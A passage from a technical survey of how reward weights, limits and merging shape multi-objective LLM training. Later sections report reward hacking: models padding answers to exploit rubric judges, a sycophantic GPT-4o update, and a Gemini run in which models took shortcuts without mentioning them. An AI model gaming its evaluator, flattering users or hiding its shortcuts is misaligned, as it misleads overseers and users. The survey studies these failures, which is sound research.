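Over the whole range, changing the weight moved all the results in the intended direction, and evaluators not used in training showed the same effect. Without the judge, the tutor told the student the answer. With the largest weight, the tutor rarely gave the answer, and the student solved fewer problems. Every tutor with a weight of 0.5 or more still beat the starting model on all three measures, so the trade-off appears only when the trained tutors are compared with each other.

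The size of the effect was hard to predict. Raising the weight λ from 0 to 0.5 produced 77% of the total drop in solutions given away. The tutor at 1.25 gave away more solutions than the one at 0.75, though this may be due to chance because the paper gives only one result per weight. Raising λ also has less effect at high weights. Once λ reaches 1, every accepted conversation gets at least as high a reward as any rejected one, and GRPO's rescaling removes much of the effect of widening the gap further. Some of the improvement at 1.5 may therefore also be due to chance.

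Training modestly reduced the tutors' own accuracy at solving math problems. On a separate benchmark, it fell from 87% before training to 86% with a weight of 0, 79% with 0.75 and 83% with 1.25.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a conditioned version, in which a rejected conversation earns −λ however well the student does. With λ at 1, this cut the share of solutions given away from 18.4% to 5.3%, but it also cut the rise in the student's success from 24.7 to 12.6 points. Under the ordinary reward with λ at 1.5, the tutor gave away about as few solutions and the student's success rose much more. When the tutor could plan privately before each reply, the conditioned version did slightly better on both measures. Conditioning reliably gave priority to the judge's verdict, but a larger weight could have much the same effect.

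The judge's answers about giving away solutions and about helpfulness became a single accept-or-reject verdict with one weight, λ, so changing λ couldn't shift the balance between them. A developer with several evaluator questions faces a more complex case.

In their work on factual answers, Chen and colleagues also varied the weight on a judge's relevance verdict. They tried only two values, too few to show how the effect grows with the weight.

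*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports a later attempt to repeat the training, using 400 steps and a smaller budget. It suggests that the same reward can produce a different balance in another setup. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on another test, roughly a tenth of the original gains. The answers became less detailed, whereas the original training had made them more detailed, and the judge preferred them to the starting model's answers only about a third of the time. The smaller run also used different training prompts, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it gives developers a reason to run their own sweep before relying on weights from a paper.

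## Changing the balance during or after training

If the weights are fixed, a developer has to train the model again to try a new balance, and the result is hard to predict. The developer can instead let a program adjust the weights during training, set a minimum for one quality while maximizing another, or choose the balance after training.

### Weights that follow the learning

A model learns some objectives much faster than others, so fixed weights keep training it on objectives it has already mastered. Lu and colleagues tried two remedies on their mathematics model, whose answers they scored on accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

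The first remedy keeps the developer's weights and rewards progress on the Pareto front. It measures progress by hypervolume, the size of the region of score combinations that at least one model found so far equals or beats. For example, two models that average (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) on two objectives cover an area of 0.32, and a new model at (0.55, 0.55) would add 0.0225. After each update, the researchers test the model on validation problems, calculate the added hypervolume ΔHV, and multiply every reward in the next batch by

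0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(ΔHV)

This gives 0.5 if the update added nothing, 0.53 in the example, and almost 2 for a very large addition.

The multiplier is the same for every score, so it can't change the balance between them. It should do very little with GRPO, which divides by the group's spread and so cancels any common factor. However, if the reward includes a KL penalty, a larger multiplier makes that penalty relatively weaker. The results fit this. The GRPO model improved on accuracy, length and clarity together under one of three sets of weights, but improved on some measures and got worse on others under the other two.

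The second remedy changes the weights themselves. At each step, the weight on objective i becomes

wᵢ · exp(η · Iᵢ / μ)

and the researchers then rescale the weights to add up to one. The constants η and μ control how fast the weights move. Iᵢ compares the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to improve objective i with the direction that would improve all the objectives together. It is large when the model can still improve a lot on objective i and when doing so also helps the others.

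The weights started equal, but the weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2 while the weight on accuracy kept growing. The table compares this run with three fixed weight settings, all trained with GRPO. Each figure is an average over the run's Pareto optimal checkpoints.

| Weights (accuracy, conciseness, clarity) | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
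| Fixed: equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed: 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| Adjusted during training | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |

The run with adjusted weights ended with the lowest weight on conciseness but produced the shortest answers. Changing the fixed weights had little effect, since doubling the weight on accuracy from 0.25 to 0.5 changed accuracy by 0.1 points.

The adjustment may have contributed less than the table suggests. Lu and colleagues also had to change other training settings for this method, including the learning-rate schedule and the usual limit on the size of updates. Their experiments with the first remedy used more ordinary settings, and there the fixed weights in the third row gave 83.7% accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.970, almost the same as the adjusted run.

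Both remedies also did little for two other models, Ministral 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which lost accuracy whenever their answers got shorter. Adjusting the weights can save effort on objectives the model learns easily, but it doesn't remove a conflict between objectives.

### More weight on scores that still vary

Comparing directions for every objective is expensive. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, replace it with a simple statistic, the coefficient of variation, which is a score's standard deviation divided by its mean over the whole batch. Each score's weight is its share of the total:

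wₖ = CVₖ / (CV₁ + … + CVₙ)

For a yes-or-no question, the coefficient is √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of answers that pass. It is 3 when 10% pass, 1 when half pass, and 0.33 when 90% pass. If 90% of answers have the right format and 10% are correct, format gets a weight of 0.1 and correctness gets 0.9.

In a tool-calling experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a training step took 69 seconds with ordinary GRPO, 180 seconds with Lu and colleagues' second method and 70 seconds with SAW. Lu and colleagues reported needing 12% fewer steps than with fixed weights, which would not make up for steps that take 2.6 times as long. (They limit the cost by using only the middle layers of the network.)

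The gains in quality were small. SAW raised tool-calling accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% under GRPO on the smaller model and from 36.3% to 36.4% on a 3-billion-parameter model. In a summarization experiment, the combined score for quality and conciseness rose from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20, but the same LLM judge did the scoring in both training and testing.

When nearly every answer meets an objective, the correction that Zheng and colleagues recommend amplifies the signal from the few remaining failures. SAW does the opposite and reduces the objective's weight, because it treats the remaining variation as noise. Amplifying can be right when a program checks the format, since the last failures are real and worth correcting. Reducing the weight can be right when an LLM judge rates clarity, since the last differences may come from the judge's own inconsistency.

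The coefficient of variation also depends on how the developer labels the scale. Ratings from 0 to 4 with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 have a coefficient of 0.5. The same ratings labeled 1 to 5 have a mean of 3 and a coefficient of 0.33, so the objective gets less weight even though the evaluator's judgments haven't changed. He, Bi and colleagues acknowledge that adding a constant to a score changes its coefficient. They tested only pairs of objectives.

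### Whose preferences an automatic weight expresses

These weights measure what the model can still learn, regardless of what the developer wants it to learn. If an LLM judge passes 99% of answers on safety, the coefficient of variation is 0.1 and SAW gives safety very little weight, even though the remaining 1% may include the answers the developer cares about most.

Under SAW, a developer can add preferences back in by giving each score a priority that multiplies its automatic weight. The researchers say that this leaves practitioners in control of priorities, but the automatic weights can outweigh the chosen priorities. Suppose a developer gives safety a priority of 0.8 and correctness 0.2, and 90% of answers pass on safety while 10% pass on correctness. The final weights are 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.08 for safety and 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.18 for correctness. Correctness then counts more than twice as much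 as safety, although the developer wanted safety to count four times as much as correctness.

In Lu and colleagues' second method, the starting weights remain as a factor throughout training, so a developer could use them to express a preference. Lu and colleagues used equal starting weights and describe the method as suited to cases where nobody has stated a preference.

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) presents a method, PAMA, that takes no preferences from the developer. It sets negative advantages to zero, then picks the weights that make the combined advantage as small as possible. With no negative values left, this always puts all the weight on the objective with the smallest advantage. The theory behind the rule guarantees a point where no small change improves every objective, but there are many such points, and the developer can't choose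 among them.

He and Maghsudi report that PAMA beat a fixed weighted sum when they trained GPT-2 to write long texts with positive sentiment. The original code wasn't public, so Lu and colleagues wrote their own version for mathematics. Its accuracy was 36%, compared with 83% for fixed weights, and its answers averaged more than 1,900 tokens. PAMA's rule may be part of the reason. When a correct answer is too long, the rule sets its negative advantage on conciseness to zero, so the model gets no credit for being correct.

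Automatic weighting is least worrying when the objectives don't conflict, because the only question is how to learn them all quickly. When they do conflict, training requires a balance between them, and a rule based on learning progress sets that balance without anyone having considered it.

### A limit instead of a weight

Some preferences are easier to state as a limit than as a weight. A developer may not know whether to weight harmlessness at 0.5 or 0.6, but may know that the average harmlessness score has to be at least 0.8. Training then maximizes the main objective among the policies that meet the limit.

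The usual method gives each limit a multiplier λ, which is a weight that training adjusts until the policy meets the limit. Lu and Jiang describe a version for GRPO:

1. Start with every multiplier at zero.
2. Sample a group of answers to each prompt and calculate the advantages separately for the main objective and each limited one.
3. Change each multiplier to max(0, λ + η · (c − r̄)), where c is the limit, r̄ is the objective's average score in the batch and η is a step size.
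4. Multiply each limited objective's advantages by its multiplier, add them to the main objective's advantages, and update the policy on the sum.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The multiplier rises while the score is below the limit and falls once the score is above it.

The earlier example of a risky request, in which answer A helps fully, B helps partly and C refuses, shows what this adds. The starting model again gives each answer equally often, and β is 0.1. With a weight of 1 on helpfulness and λ on harmlessness, the formula for the best policy gives:

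| Limit on harmlessness | Multiplier λ | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| At least 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| At least 0.8 | 1.15 | 0.39 | 0.80 |

Most values of this weight have little effect, and the results from 0.5 to 0.8 all come from weights between 0.94 and 1.15. Instead of setting the weight by hand, a developer can specify the desired result as a limit and let training find the weight that meets it.

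Limits should also be less sensitive to the scale of the scores. If a judge uses only a narrow part of its scale, or if GRPO's rescaling shrinks a score's influence, the average stays below the limit and the multiplier keeps rising to compensate. But the rescaling can still lead to a policy that meets the limit but isn't the best one that does. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) leaves out GRPO's division by the spread because it changes the update the theory calls for.

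Developers can combine limits with weights. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), the developer chooses weights for the "soft" objectives, while training finds multipliers for the "hard" ones. Safe RLHF, a 2024 method and an influential early example of constrained training for language models, maximizes helpfulness while limiting a separate score for harm. Tsoi and Dönmez took their two models for scoring helpfulness and harm from that work.

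Constrained training can fail if no policy can meet a limit, because the multiplier keeps growing until the main objective has almost no effect. Girgis and colleagues rescale the multipliers so that one limit can dominate the update when necessary without making training unstable. The policy also takes many steps to respond to the multiplier, so the two can overshoot in turn, much as Xu and colleagues' automatic weights did. The paper on last-iterate convergence addresses this by proving that a modified update settles on a final policy.

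A limit on an average also allows very uneven answers. In the last row of the table, the policy meets the limit of 0.8 but gives the fully compliant answer A 22% of the time. The paper on budget-aware agents limits a rate instead. Its agents have spending budgets, each with its own multiplier that rises when the share of attempts that overspend exceeds an allowed rate. A developer could limit the share of harmful answers in the same way, though the limit would cover only answers the evaluator counts as harmful.

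### Writing the balance into the prompt

If users want different balances, the developer can train one model to accept the weights as part of its input. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues) puts the weights at the start of every prompt and trains on eleven settings, from all the weight on one objective to all the weight on the other. Training maximizes the usual weighted sum, minus a penalty when the average scores are too far from the weights.

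The weights here are unusual because they set target scores as well as the trade-off between scores. If a user asks for 0.8 and 0.2 and the model averages 0.8 and 0.5, the penalty pushes the second score down toward 0.2. The researchers accept this because they want the model to match the user's request rather than score as high as possible.

One paper compared its method with three others on two pairs of objectives. The rank correlation between the weights and the results is 1 if both are in the same order.

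| Method | Rank correlation, humor and helpfulness | Rank correlation, harmlessness and helpfulness | Hypervolume, humor and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the prompt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14.2 | 10.2 |
| Separate model for each set of weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Merged specialists | 1.00 | 0.96 | 6.1 | 8.9 |
| Desired scores in the prompt | 0.78 | 0.91 | 6.7 | 9.3 |

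The researchers say that their method significantly outperforms all the others on rank correlation, but separately trained models also scored 1.00. The correlation measures only the order of the results, so it tests the direction of change but not its predictability. A model could score 1.00 even if nearly all of the change happened between two neighboring settings.

The hypervolumes are harder to interpret, partly because the separate models covered only five settings instead of eleven, which lowers their hypervolume somewhat. If training worked perfectly, a model that handles every balance could not beat a model of the same size at the one balance that model was trained for. The large gap for humor and helpfulness therefore suggests that the separate models fell well short of what they could have reached.

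Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues use a simpler procedure, MO-ODPO, in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (2025). For each prompt, they draw random weights, write them into the prompt and sample two answers. Reward models score both answers on each objective, and the answer with the higher weighted sum becomes the preferred one. Training then makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

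One test prompt asks how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the model advised against it and listed the risks. With 0.8 on harmlessness, it declined to help and mentioned the possible penalties. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same kind of prompts explained how to fake a résumé at the helpfulness setting and gave a bare refusal at the harmlessness setting.

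The results depend on which weights are used in training. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On a summarization task, drawing mostly even weights produced a model that gave nearly the same balance whatever weights were in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing a suitable mix for each task, so a developer has to test for them. They write that weights in the prompt "can guide the outcomes but not guarantee them".

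### Merging models and picking the nearest

Another method, rewarded soups, trains one specialist model per objective and then averages their parameters:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the full sets of parameters of the first and second specialists. Merging requires no further training, but averaging two models' parameters may not average their behavior. When Gupta and colleagues trained the specialists with the same kind of preference comparisons as MO-ODPO, the merged models covered the widest range of balances and reached the highest scores on each single objective. When balancing the two objectives, however, they did worse than MO-ODPO, which the researchers attribute to each specialist doing poorly on the objective it wasn't trained for.

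Merging models that already have similar balances should be safer. Tsoi and Dönmez tested this with their helpfulness and harmlessness models. They wanted to match models trained directly at weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, using only models trained at other weights. They either took the model with the nearest weight or merged the two neighbors, for example those at 0.2 and 0.4 to replace the one at 0.3. The table shows the average difference from direct training, leaving out the target of 0.5:

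| Method | Difference in helpfulness | Difference in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest of three models (0, 0.5, 1) | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Nearest of six models (0, 0.2, … 1) | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Merging two neighbors from the six | 1.11 | 1.18 |

Across the full range of weights, helpfulness changed by 10.7 points and harm by 15.6. Merging therefore produced about as much error as setting the weight wrong by 0.1. Picking the nearest of six models was about as accurate on helpfulness, but its error on harm was equivalent to setting the weight wrong by 0.15. Its worst case was at a target weight of 0.1, where the nearest model, trained only on harmlessness, scored 4.9 points lower on harm.

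Neither merging nor using the nearest of six models reliably matched direct training. Merging showed no detectable difference from direct training in 5 of 10 comparisons, and using the nearest model showed none in 2 of 10. Tsoi and Dönmez recommend training directly when the exact behavior matters.

Some of the error probably comes from the directly trained models that the merged models were meant to match. The merged model's helpfulness score was far off at 0.9, but the model trained directly at 0.9 scored 4.8, below both of its neighbors (5.8 at 0.8 and 8.5 at 1). Any merged model that scored between those neighbors would have missed. A second training run at 0.9 might have scored closer to the merged model than to the first run.

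### A small set of models

A developer who can train only a few models may waste some of them by spacing the weights evenly, because different weights can produce nearly the same behavior. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, compared answers to the question "Is it wrong to kill rabbits for fun?" from versions of a model with different weights on two safety-related scores. The answer at equal weights was almost identical to the answer with all the weight on the second score. An answer at weights of 0.70 and 0.30 was clearly different from the answers at both extremes.

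Their algorithm, PALM, looks for a small set of models that includes, for every possible weighting, at least one whose weighted reward is close to the best achievable. It starts with a grid of candidate weights and trains a model for a new candidate only if the existing models might not be good enough there. It can check this without training because the best achievable reward is a convex function of the weights, so between two weightings that reward is never above the straight line joining their values.

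In the three-answer example without a KL penalty, the best reward is 1.0 with all the weight on helpfulness and 0.6 at equal weights. Halfway between these weightings, with 0.75 of the weight on helpfulness, the best reward is at most 0.8. A model that always gives answer A earns 0.8 at that weighting, so training another model for it could not raise the reward.

PALM then removes models that the others make unnecessary. On a task with three objectives, it reduced 61 candidate weightings to 14 training runs or equivalent settings and kept 6 of them. With four objectives, it reduced 14,911 candidates to 11 or 12 runs and kept 5. PALM's sets usually came closer to the best achievable reward than sets of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights.

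But a model that is nearly optimal for a user's weights may not behave as the user expects. In the three-answer example, the best possible reward at every weighting can be achieved with a set of just two models, one that always gives A and one that always gives C. A user who asks for equal weights would still get either full help or a refusal. Kim and colleagues suggest letting developers or users compare the models' answers, which avoids the problem as long as the set includes a compromise.

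### Asking for the balance in words

Most users change a model's behavior by asking for what they want. Chang and colleagues used 2,048 rewriting requests, such as "make this slightly more formal", to test how well this works.

Suppose a user asks for a text that is 0.4 harder to read and equally formal, and the model makes it 0.3 harder and 0.3 more formal. Miscalibration, as a share of the requested change, is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The side effect, as a share of the total movement, is 0.3/0.42 = 0.71. Llama 3.3's median side effect was almost the same, so even the best model typically changed other attributes about as much as the one it was asked to change.

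Part of the cause is that models change separate qualities together. When the researchers asked Llama 3.3 for harder texts without mentioning formality, the texts also became more formal. The median distance between the model's output and the requested point was 0.40 when the request was to raise or lower both difficulty and formality, and 0.54 when it was to raise one and lower the other.

Giving Llama 3.1 8B more specific instructions and dropping the request to change nothing else reduced miscalibration from 0.67 to 0.44, but side effects stayed high. Sampling several rewrites and keeping the one closest to the request worked better. Llama 3.1 8B had a lower median error with four samples than any of the larger models had with one. It could therefore produce good rewrites, but rarely did so on the first try.

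Reinforcement learning can make such rewrites more likely. In the simpler test, which covered only difficulty and formality, the training cut Llama 3.1 8B's average error from 0.30 to 0.12 and its miscalibration from 0.99 to 0.29. Side effects rose slightly, from 0.15 to 0.16, but the starting figure was artificially low because, before training, the model copied the text unchanged for 13% of requests, which causes no side effects.

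The researchers also report that training raised side effects from 0.22 to 0.32 for requests that change both qualities in the same direction, and lowered them only from 0.33 to 0.32 for requests that change the qualities in opposite directions. The gap between the two kinds of request almost closed, mainly because the first kind got worse.

Performance worsened on the objective that the reward left out. When the researchers rewarded only movement in the requested direction, side effects rose to 0.37. When they rewarded only the absence of side effects, side effects fell to 0.03, but miscalibration rose to 1.46, which was worse than leaving the text unchanged.

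## When the model learns to satisfy the evaluator

Training raises the evaluator's score, and at first the quality the score is meant to measure often improves too. Later, the policy may find ways to raise the score without improving the quality, which is called reward hacking. Ichihara and colleagues' translation model, for example, raised its readability score by no longer writing in Japanese. Reward hacking undermines the weights because a weight acts on the score, even when the score no longer reflects the quality.

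Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

score = q + B + ε

Here q is the answer's true quality, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, and ε is random error. Random errors, such as a judge's changing verdicts on the same answer, mostly cancel out over many answers, but biases don't, because the same feature earns extra points every time. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as training in which the average B rises while the average q stays level or falls.

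With several objectives, the reward becomes

R = w₁(q₁ + B₁ + ε₁) + … + wₙ(qₙ + Bₙ + εₙ)

Each weight multiplies both the quality a judge measures and the judge's bias by the same number. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.2 to 0.6 triples the reward for being helpful and for anything the judge mistakes for helpfulness.

### How a policy finds a bias

Nobody can observe q directly, so Wang and colleagues added known biases to a reward and studied the effects. One LLM judge scored each answer as usual. A second judge looked for one feature, and answers with that feature got a bonus of 0.5. The bonus was large, since the researchers counted an ordinary score above 0.5 as a success. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical conversations (HealthBench) and on prompts with detailed instructions (VerInstruct), using four features on each dataset.

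In six of the eight runs, the reward kept rising while the score without the bonus leveled off or fell. The starting point of the hacking varied widely:

| Feature that earned the bonus | Dataset | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Praise for its own answer | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
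| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| A fixed format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Praise for its own answer | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. On both datasets, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher.

The covariance rule for a single training step explains this order. If b is 1 for answers with the feature and 0 for the rest, and the bonus is α, then the covariance between the feature and the reward is

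Cov(b, ordinary score) + α · Var(b)

The first term is positive if good answers tend to have the feature, and the feature then spreads even without a bonus. It is negative if bad answers tend to have the feature, which delays the hacking. The second term is close to zero when the policy almost never produces the feature. Wang and colleagues suspect that the other two runs, with blessing phrases on VerInstruct and a fixed format on HealthBench, showed no hacking because the features were so rare. If they are right, the biases to worry about most are ones that reward something good answers already tend to have, such as length.

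How much hacking hurt the model depended on which feature earned the bonus. On HealthBench, ordinary training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. The model that earned a bonus for praising itself fell to 36.1, while the other two that learned to hack ended slightly above their starting score. On a separate test of instruction-following, all three hacking models from VerInstruct scored below the untrained model.

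### Buying back points on easy criteria

Even with an unbiased judge, points on easy criteria can make up for a serious failure in a weighted sum, as they did for the answer with the wrong dose of sodium bicarbonate. Training makes this worse because the policy learns the easy criteria faster. On a checklist of 30 equally weighted criteria for a question about a sick baby, an answer that leaves out the advice to seek emergency care loses a thirtieth of the reward. The policy can recover that without any medical judgment by mentioning one more minor point, such as fluids.

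*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures this effect in a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on medical prompts, most with 20 to 30 criteria each. The paper reports two scores on HealthBench. Coverage is based on the criteria specific to each conversation, the kind of checklist that training rewards. Appropriateness is based on criteria that clinicians wrote and that training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

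Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model's answers were about four times as long as before training. To the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria, one of which required that it not bury the referral in text.

The researchers also showed pairs of answers to two LLM judges without any checklist. The table gives the share of clear verdicts that favored the untrained model, in medicine and three other fields:

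| Field | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro favored the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna favored the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0% | 1% |

The change in medicine differs slightly from the main result because this comparison used 200 prompts per field. Medicine is the only field in which both judges preferred the untrained model. In writing, the same kind of reward improved the model on every measure, and the researchers don't know why.

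The researchers could see the problem in the medical reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 prompts and had the training judge score them again. Naming an additional item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Adding a needless high-risk test changed it by 0.3 points, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A paraphrase that kept the meaning added about 1 point, so the effects of the added test and the deleted recommendation are hardly distinguishable from noise. A developer could run the same check on any reward with little effort.

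### Which explanations failed

The obvious suspect is length, so the researchers halved the limit on it. They also tried other weights and several ways of combining the same criteria:

| Medical model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
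| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating based on the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| The whole checklist as one pass-or-fail group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Halving the limit made the answers 42% shorter but hardly more appropriate. The new weights, which tripled the value of critical criteria and gave none to duplicates and formatting, didn't help either. A KL penalty with β at 0.04 restored appropriateness, but only by keeping the model close to its starting point on both measures. The training data didn't cause the problem, because a model fine-tuned on good answers from the same dataset, without reinforcement learning, reached 66.3. Switching to another evaluation judge barely changed the ranking of the methods.

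Grouping did help. A group of criteria earns its combined weight only if the answer meets all of them, which changes what is worth learning. Suppose a group has three criteria with a weight of 1 each. The policy meets two of them 90% of the time and the third, the correct decision, 20% of the time, each independently. Under a sum, raising any of these rates by 10 percentage points adds 0.1 to the average reward. With grouping, raising the third rate adds

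3 · 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.24

while raising one of the others adds

3 · 0.1 · 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.05

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, about a third. ProRubric, the researchers' method, also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric recovered 10.8 points. In science, grouping alone recovered at most 3.2 points and ProRubric 7.5.

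Most of the loss in medicine therefore remained. The researchers attribute it to compensation between groups, because the groups' points are still added together. This can't be the whole explanation, because the version with a single group has no other groups to compensate for it, and its answers were no more appropriate. More likely, the judge rewards exhaustive answers however the criteria are combined. Under the weighted sum, adding correct material that no criterion required raised the medical reward by 22.7 points, three times as much as merely naming an item.

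### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

An exhaustive answer can score too high because the judge gives credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet, or because the checklist has no criterion against padding. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two causes separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science checklists, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models from different companies then checked the judges' verdicts.

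Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three checkers rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training, most of the policy's new gains under the weak judge came from credit the judge gave by mistake. The mistakes were of three types, which were about equally common. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred a statement that the answer never made, or accepted something on the right topic in place of the specific claim the criterion required. The strong judge made the same types of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

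A stronger judge did not solve the second problem. The three checkers preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts when they compared answers using the medical checklists, but they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared answers without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

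The checklists help explain this. Criteria that require something to be present had 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the absence of a fault, such as a false statement, had 8.6%. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. During training, the share of presence criteria satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each model only once and describe this evidence as correlational, but it fits the medical result in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. A policy that earns points for every addition and loses almost none for padding will write long answers, even if the criteria are grouped.

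### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed checklist also gives the policy a stable target. If "well organized" earns points on every prompt, a policy can collect them by opening every answer with a bulleted summary. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore left out a random part of each checklist at every training step. It scored all answers in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stayed comparable.

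This doesn't change the balance between criteria on average. Let dₖ be the difference between an answer's verdict on criterion k and the group's average verdict. With the full checklist, the answer's lead over the group is u = w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ. If each criterion is left out with probability f, independently of the others, the lead has

mean (1 − f) · u and variance f(1 − f) · (w₁²d₁² + … + wₙ²dₙ²)

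GRPO's rescaling removes the constant factor in the mean, so the main effect of dropping criteria is the added noise. If one answer leads by 1 point on a single criterion and another leads by 0.1 on each of ten criteria, then with f at 0.5 and all weights at 1, the variance of the lead is 0.25 for the first and 0.025 for the second. Dropping criteria should therefore slow the learning of tricks that exploit one criterion more than it slows broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

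The models had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them on separate benchmarks. With the full checklist, the 8-billion-parameter medical model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72%.

| Criteria left out (8B model) | Medicine: best score | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
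|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. The best scores were similar with and without dropping, so stopping at the right step would have worked better than continuing with half the criteria. In science, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropping. However, dropping criteria adds no judge calls, while a developer needs the stronger judge to know when to stop, and Yang and colleagues say that judge costs 20 times as much as the training judge.

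Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and each independently has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. When the researchers dropped similar criteria as a group, the stronger judge's scores late in training improved further in both fields and at every model size.

### Two cases from AI companies

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains on several reward signals and that "their relative weighting" shapes the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened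 its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A new signal can weaken the existing reward without anyone lowering its weight. If a new score is uncorrelated with the existing reward and varies as much between answers, GRPO's rescaling cuts the existing reward's effective weight from 1 to 0.71. OpenAI doesn't name its algorithm or publish its reward weights. It also calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update included memory changes and newer data, so it is unknown how much of the problem the ratings caused.

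The tests before the release missed the problem. OpenAI did not require a sycophancy evaluation for release, and its other evaluations looked good. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was unlikely to reveal that users were rewarding flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

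The second case concerns what an evaluator can see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

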